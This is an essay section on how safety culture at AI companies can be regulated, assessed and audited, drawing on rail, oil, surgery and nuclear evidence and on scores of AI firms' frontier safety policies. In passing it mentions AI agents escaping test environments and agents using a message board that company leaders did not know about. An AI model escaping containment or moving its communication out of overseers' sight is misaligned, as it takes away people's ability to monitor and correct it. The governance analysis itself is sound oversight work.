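A company can answer objections in writing, protect people who report mistakes and let staff halt an internal test whatever its competitors do. Long delays depend more on what competitors do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than the ad hoc decisions to slow down that companies had offered so far.

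Regulation can reduce the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions by requiring them of every company at once. It can also give outsiders access that no company would grant on its own. Barkett and colleagues conclude from the Boeing case that a strong internal culture is necessary but needs independent oversight to work as intended. Amodei now asks for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on speed.

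A law may get people to adopt a practice without producing its benefits, however, as surgical checklists show. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, had teams in eight hospitals pause to introduce themselves and confirm basic details aloud. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients. Ontario then required hospitals to report publicly on their use of such checklists, and nearly all said they complied. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found that deaths at 101 hospitals went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a change that could have been due to chance. The results may differ because Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent and the first study had no control group, but a team can also tick every box without anyone listening.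 A regulator who wants more than ticked boxes has to look at particular cases, such as five objections from last year and what the company did about each.

National law also applies only within a country's borders. Anthropic has argued that a pause would need all the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. One critic, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, doubted that the company meant it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

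## How safety culture is assessed

People trying to improve safety culture at AI companies, whether through laws or from within the companies, need a way to tell whether they are succeeding. Older industries have been trying to assess safety culture for decades. In 2009, Norway's rail safety authority gave the national rail administration a three-year authorization on condition that it improve its safety management, including its safety culture. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) reports that the administration hired the consultancy DNV to assess the culture and to repeat the assessment a year and a half later. The second assessment could show whether the culture had changed. But because the administration needed to show improvement and had hired its own assessor, an outsider would want to know how DNV reached its results.

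### Methods and their blind spots

Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on Safety Culture*, describe three layers of organizational culture, much as Schein does. An assessor can observe behavior directly, and can ask about attitudes or infer them from behavior. Core values are much harder to assess and probably require ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among the people under study. No single method covers all three layers, so a good assessment combines several.

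| Method | What an assessor can learn | What the assessor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Climate survey | How staff in every team rate the priority of safety | Dangers that staff don't know about or are afraid to mention |
| Interviews | Why people act as they do, with examples | How common those examples are |
| Observation | What people do when a test fails before a launch | Rare events, and what people do when nobody is watching |
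| Document review | Who approved a decision, and how they answered objections | Conversations that nobody wrote down |
| Indicators | Trends, such as the number of days it takes to resolve a reported concern | Whether the solution was any good |

Some assessors summarize the results on a maturity scale. The best-known one, which Parker, Lawrie and Hudson published in 2006, extends Westrum's three types to five levels: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. They based the descriptions of the levels on interviews with oil and gas executives. To use such a scale at an AI company, an assessor could ask each team what happens after an agent escapes its test environment. At a reactive company, people act only after an escape has hurt someone. At a calculative one, they follow a procedure and count the escapes. At a generative one, they also look for failed escape attempts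 that didn't trigger an alarm.

Disagreement between teams about the level is often more useful than the level itself. A single level for the whole company can mislead, because a company may investigate accidents very well and still ignore its contractors. The scale is also based on executives' experience of good and bad companies, not on evidence that companies at higher levels have fewer disasters.

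Assessors also have to decide which kind of safety they are asking about. Wright, Canham and Watson (2017) argue in *Assessing safety culture* for distinguishing occupational safety, such as preventing falls, from process safety, such as preventing explosions. BP confused the two before the Texas City accident. At an AI company, an engineer rating the statement "my manager takes safety seriously" might think of offensive chatbot answers, stolen model weights or a model that escapes human control, and could give each a different score.

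One way to avoid this is to start from the dangers. *Can a company measure its own Safety Culture?* (2016) describes how the consultancy DNV GL assessed its own culture. The company first listed its main health and safety risks, then described how a world-class safety culture would "look and feel", and finally measured its current state. This order makes sense, but a company that writes its own description of the ideal may leave out whatever it does worst.

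### An average that hides a team

Suppose an AI company with 200 employees surveys them about safety, and everyone answers. The 180 people outside the safety team give an average score of 4.2 out of 5 to statements such as "my manager would delay a launch to fix a safety problem". The 20 safety staff give an average of 2.1. The company's average is

(180 × 4.2 + 20 × 2.1) / 200 = 798 / 200 = 3.99.

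A board that sees only this number will probably be satisfied. If the safety staff had agreed with everyone else, the average would have been 4.2, so the whole safety team's distrust lowers it by only 0.21.

The average can also improve as the problem gets worse. It rises to 4.09 if half of the 20 safety staff stop answering surveys because nothing ever changes, and to 4.2 if all 20 resign and the company doesn't replace them.

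A common statistical check might not catch this either. Before researchers treat a group's average as a shared climate, they usually test whether its members agree. One index compares the variance of the answers with the variance that random answers would produce, which is 2 on a five-point scale. If everyone within each of the two groups gave about the same score, the variance across the company would be about 0.4, and the index would be 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8, above the 0.7 that researchers often accept. The index is high because 90 percent of the staff agree with each other, even though the other 10 percent know the most about the subject.

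An assessor should therefore break the results down by team, and then find out why the safety staff disagree. They may know about problems that others have never seen, but they could also have higher standards or be in a dispute with one director. These questions would help to tell the explanations apart:

1. Which statements did the safety staff score lowest? A shortage of computing power calls for a different remedy from managers who ignore test results.
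2. What happened the last three times they reported a serious problem? The assessor can compare their accounts with emails and launch records.
3. What do the other 180 people base their scores on? If none of them has ever seen a safety problem threaten a launch date, their 4.2 is a guess about their managers.
4. When did the scores diverge, and do people who have left the safety team agree with those who stayed?

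Breaking down results by team may make people in small teams fear that managers can work out who said what. Members of a team of four are much easier to identify than members of a team of 20. The company can ask an outsider to hold the answers and publish results only for larger groups, but the average for a larger group would hide a problem confined to a team of four.

### Do good scores predict fewer accidents?

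Researchers have plenty of evidence about safety climate and workplace injuries. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies. Safety climate had a correlation of 0.49 with safe behavior among individuals (31 samples, 15,327 people) and 0.51 among groups (10 samples, 598 groups), on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship.

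These are strong relationships by the standards of psychology. But in many of the studies, the same employees rated both the climate and their own behavior, so people who generally give high marks would have strengthened the correlation.

Accident records are harder to influence in this way. Christian and colleagues found that group climate was more closely related to accidents and injuries than any other factor they examined, including personality and job attitudes. Safety knowledge correlated strongly with safe behavior (0.61), but its correlation with accidents was only −0.11 and could have been due to chance. This fits the systems view, since a well-informed worker can still get hurt if the rest of the group works unsafely.

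Many studies of safety climate and injuries measured climate after the injuries had happened. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated studies of injuries that happened before the climate survey from studies of injuries that happened after it. A negative correlation between climate and injuries means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries.

| What came first | What came later | Samples | Correlation |
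|---|---|---|---|
| A group's climate | Its injuries | 11 | −0.24 |
| A group's injuries | Its climate | 10 | −0.29 |
| Individuals' injuries | Their view of the climate | 32 | −0.16 |

The first two correlations are nearly the same size, so injuries seem to change the safety climate about as much as the climate predicts injuries. When a colleague gets hurt, people think less of their company's approach to safety. A low score may therefore reflect past accidents as well as predict future ones, and a high score may partly reflect luck in having had few accidents.

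A correlation of −0.24 is useful for comparing many groups but is a weak basis for judging one. If climate and injuries both followed a normal distribution, about 58 percent of groups with an above-average climate would have fewer injuries than the average group, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. Beus and colleagues also estimate that the true correlation could lie between −0.65 and 0.18, depending on the setting, so in some workplaces a better climate might not go with fewer injuries.

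Survey predictions also seem to become less accurate over time. The studies that measured safety climate before counting injuries tracked injuries for about nine months on average, and the longer the period, the weaker the relationship between climate and injuries. The length of the period accounted for 39 percent of the variation in results, though there were only 11 such studies. An AI company that reorganizes every few months should probably not rely on last year's survey.

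Employees' views of management's commitment to safety were the most dependable part of the surveys. They correlated at −0.30 with later injuries, and they were the only part for which Beus and colleagues could rule out a correlation of zero across settings. An assessor who can ask only a few questions should therefore ask how managers behave when safety conflicts with other goals.

Safety climate surveys and injury records both contain errors. Many surveys also ask how dangerous the job is, which can make climate look more predictive of injuries than it is. Roofers will report more danger than accountants and suffer more injuries even if both companies are equally careful. Injury records are incomplete, and a company can have a good record because its staff are afraid to report injuries. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries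 go unreported, for reasons such as fear of punishment or of losing a bonus.

More recent researchers still consider safety climate a useful predictor. He et al. (2019), in *How is safety climate formed*, call it a "robust" predictor, citing several reviews. That is fair in that the relationship keeps appearing, but *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) concluded that the path from climate through behavior to accidents is less clear-cut than commonly assumed.

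Evidence from nuclear power is more relevant to the accidents that worry AI researchers. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed staff at nearly all US nuclear plants and compared their answers with plant performance. Plants with better survey scores tended to perform better at the time, but the scores were less consistently linked to later performance. None of the plants had a meltdown, so even this study could not test whether the survey predicts a disaster.

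The evidence applies only partly to AI developers. It comes mostly from factories, mines, hospitals and oil platforms, where the person who ignores a rule is often the one who gets hurt. At an AI company, a careless test may harm people outside the company, and an assessor could learn nothing from the company's own injury record about how it handles dangerous models. The finding about managers is the most likely to apply, because staff everywhere learn from their managers which goals matter.

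### The survey before the Snorre blowout

A 2003 survey gave a fairly favorable picture of safety culture on the Norwegian oil and gas platform Snorre Alpha. The next year, the operator, Statoil, lost control of a well during work to reuse an old well slot, and gas escaped from the seabed beneath the platform. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, credit the crew's imagination with preventing a disaster. Antonsen, in *Assessing Safety Culture*, compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout to see how well the survey had predicted such problems.

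The investigators described a much worse organization than the survey had suggested. Norway's petroleum regulator found that people had broken procedures and assessed risks badly, and that managers had not been involved enough. A regulator relying on the survey in 2003 would have had little reason to send inspectors.

The staff may have believed what they said. Wackers and Coeckelbergh blame a culture of improving business performance that extended to safety-critical work. People under such pressure can sincerely value safety and believe they are following the rules that matter, especially if everyone around them takes the same shortcuts. A questionnaire can record that belief, but checking whether it is true requires comparing the well plan with the procedures.

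The investigations are also an imperfect standard, because the investigators already knew the outcome. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of how Norway's petroleum industry uses the concept of culture, warns that blaming a poor culture can end the search for causes too early. It adds that investigators who used "poor culture" to describe widespread rule-breaking may have encouraged companies to focus on enforcing rules. The Snorre survey may also have detected a real strength, since the same organization's crew improvised well in an emergency.

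Good scores preceded a serious accident on one platform. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it is enough reason not to let a favorable survey replace an inspection. Unfavorable answers are usually better evidence than favorable ones, because most employees have more to lose than to gain by criticizing their managers.

### Scores from published policies

Outsiders can't survey the staff of an AI company without its help, so some of them score its documents instead. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published policies in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria, and three of these concern culture:

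- **Tone from the top:** the policy expresses a strong commitment to managing risk.
- **Risk culture:** it promises to build such a culture, or includes parts of one, such as training and safety drills.
- **Speaking up:** it sets out whistleblowing procedures and encourages staff to report violations.

The researchers scored each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for the highest possible standard. The culture score is the average of the three criterion scores.

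| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up | Culture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50 | 50 | 90 | 63 |
| xAI | 50 | 50 | 75 | 58 |
| G42 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 47 |
| NVIDIA | 25 | 75 | 10 | 37 |
| Microsoft | 10 | 10 | 75 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 25 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Amazon | 50 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 25 | 0 | 12 |
| Magic | 25 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Naver | 25 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
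| Cohere | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Meta | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The criterion on speaking up is the most useful of the three because it rewards specific promises, and a former employee could say whether the company had kept them. Anthropic scored 90 percent for promising an anonymous reporting channel, protection from retaliation, and a way to take complaints about the executive in charge of the policy to the board.

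The other two criteria are easier to satisfy with written statements. xAI received 50 percent for tone partly because its policy says it "seriously considers safety and security". It also received 50 percent for risk culture, partly because it might survey its employees about future developments in AI. Anthropic received 50 percent for risk culture because it has mandatory training in information security, which is a real practice but covers only a small part of risk culture.

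xAI also shows how far words and conduct can differ. It has the second-highest culture score, but Stelling and colleagues gave it the lowest score of all 12 companies, 5 percent, for its measures to reduce risk. They also point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on the model, although its policy had promised to share the results of evaluations.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a policy contains a commitment, and can't tell whether the company keeps it or does more than it promised. They also disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third for culture. They publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can disagree with particular judgments.

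The scores describe policies from 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that was scored. They are most useful for identifying commitments that the policies lack. Meta's 3 percent means that its policy included no whistleblowing procedure, an omission that anyone could check and Meta could correct. The scores don't measure how much Meta's engineers cared about danger compared with Anthropic's.

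### What auditors would examine

Assessing a developer's conduct requires inside access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that independent experts examine AI developers using information the companies don't publish. The auditors would assess the whole organization and its models, including models it never releases.

Depending on the purpose of the audit, auditors could see governance records, interview staff, and check how the company divides its computing power. If executives say that safety research gets a fifth of that power, for example, auditors can easily compare the claim with the actual allocation.

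Interviews and records are most informative when used together. An auditor could pick 20 alerts from the past six months, read what people wrote about each, and ask the person on call whether they had felt free to stop the test. A review like this at OpenAI between June 27 and July 7 could have shown that the responders knew about the agents' message board but the leaders did not.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review culture and governance periodically, since these change slowly, and that automated checks monitor what changes daily. A serious incident or a new release would trigger an extra review. The periodic reviews should probably be frequent, because a fast-growing company can have a largely new workforce within two years.

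They also define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so an audit could miss a problem that managers were determined to hide.

Staff may hide problems too. They may fear for their jobs, and many employees of AI companies own shares that could lose value after a bad audit. Auditors can reduce this fear by choosing the interviewees themselves, speaking to so many people that no answer stands out, and including contractors and former employees. Former employees are especially useful to interview because they no longer depend on the company for promotion, although some will have grievances.

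Auditors also need protection from pressure. Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. The company would normally pay for its own audit, as the Norwegian rail administration did, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to this arrangement.

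### Do revisions follow evidence or competitors?

Barkett and colleagues suggest a test based on how AI companies revise their safety policies over time, which needs no inside access because the old versions are public. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, and it should refine or strengthen the thresholds at which it takes precautions. If its standards are slipping, its revisions should follow competitors' moves, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let the company relax its safeguards when rivals do so should become more firmly established.

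Stelling and colleagues made a start on this by comparing successive versions of two companies' policies. In February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but in its August version it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had set one of its warning thresholds at AI research going, for example, twice as fast as in 2020–2024. In its next version, it replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and added a clause that let it consider how much risk its model would add to the risk competitors' models already posed.

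These changes fit the pattern of slipping standards, but they could also reflect learning. A third possible explanation is that lawyers prefer vaguer promises because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy. The law was meant to make promises binding, but it could lead companies to promise less. The proposed test does not account for this possibility.

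A company's explanation for changing a safety commitment helps but may not settle whether its standards are slipping. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development even if other companies did not pause. It published its reasons at length, so readers could judge the argument, which they could not do for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. But people whose standards are slipping can also give sincere and detailed reasons, as NASA's engineers did for accepting damaged O-rings.

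The larger difficulty is that the timing of a revision is weak evidence of its cause. Suppose that important safety findings and important moves by competitors each occur about twice a month, at random. Any revision would then have an 86 percent chance of having a safety finding within the month before it, and a 75 percent chance of having at least one event of each kind, so most revisions would seem to support both explanations.

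Researchers could still make the test work by examining the content of policy changes as well as their dates. Coders who don't know when a company made a change could judge whether it strengthens or weakens the policy. Other people could then check whether the change addresses a specific finding, such as a new way around a safeguard. If a company weakens its rules on cyberattacks soon after a competitor's launch and cites no new evidence about cyberattacks, that would count against the company. Barkett and colleagues would also put former employees' accounts on the same timeline, which could show whether people inside the company saw standards slipping when the text changed.

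### Gaming, and too few accidents

Any measure that affects a company's license, sales or reputation gives people a reason to improve the number without improving safety. Suppose staff at an AI company report 40 concerns in a quarter. Managers resolve 30 minor ones in an average of 5 days, while 10 serious ones have been open for 100 days. If the company counts only resolved concerns, it can truthfully report an average of 5 days. Including the current age of the open ones gives

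(30 × 5 + 10 × 100) / 40 ≈ 29 days,

and this figure keeps rising until someone deals with them. Managers could then bring it down by closing the serious concerns with a sentence of boilerplate. An assessor would have to read some of the closed cases and ask the people who reported them whether anything had changed.

Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria against gaming and let auditors choose their own metrics. A company can't prepare as easily if it doesn't know which 20 alerts the auditors will select. But it would be unfair to hide the standard from the managers who have to meet it. A sensible compromise is to publish the standard without telling the company which alerts will be checked.

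Even an honest and well-designed score would be almost impossible to validate against catastrophes. In a hypothetical group of 12 AI developers, six have a good safety culture and a 2 percent chance each of a major accident every year, while six have a poor one and a 4 percent chance each. Over ten years, we should expect about 1.2 major accidents in the good group and 2.4 in the poor group. But there is a 36 percent chance that the poor group would have no more accidents than the good group. Ten years is also a very long time in this industry, and nobody would want to wait for major accidents in order to validate a score.

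Researchers can instead test scores against events that happen often. They could check whether teams with low scores take longer to act on alerts, or report fewer of the incidents that auditors later find in the logs. If so, the survey at least measures something that matters for everyday safety. Until someone has done this at AI companies, an assessor has better grounds for reporting what a company did, for example that it answered 18 of last year's 20 written objections and delayed two launches because of them, than for giving its culture a score out of 100.
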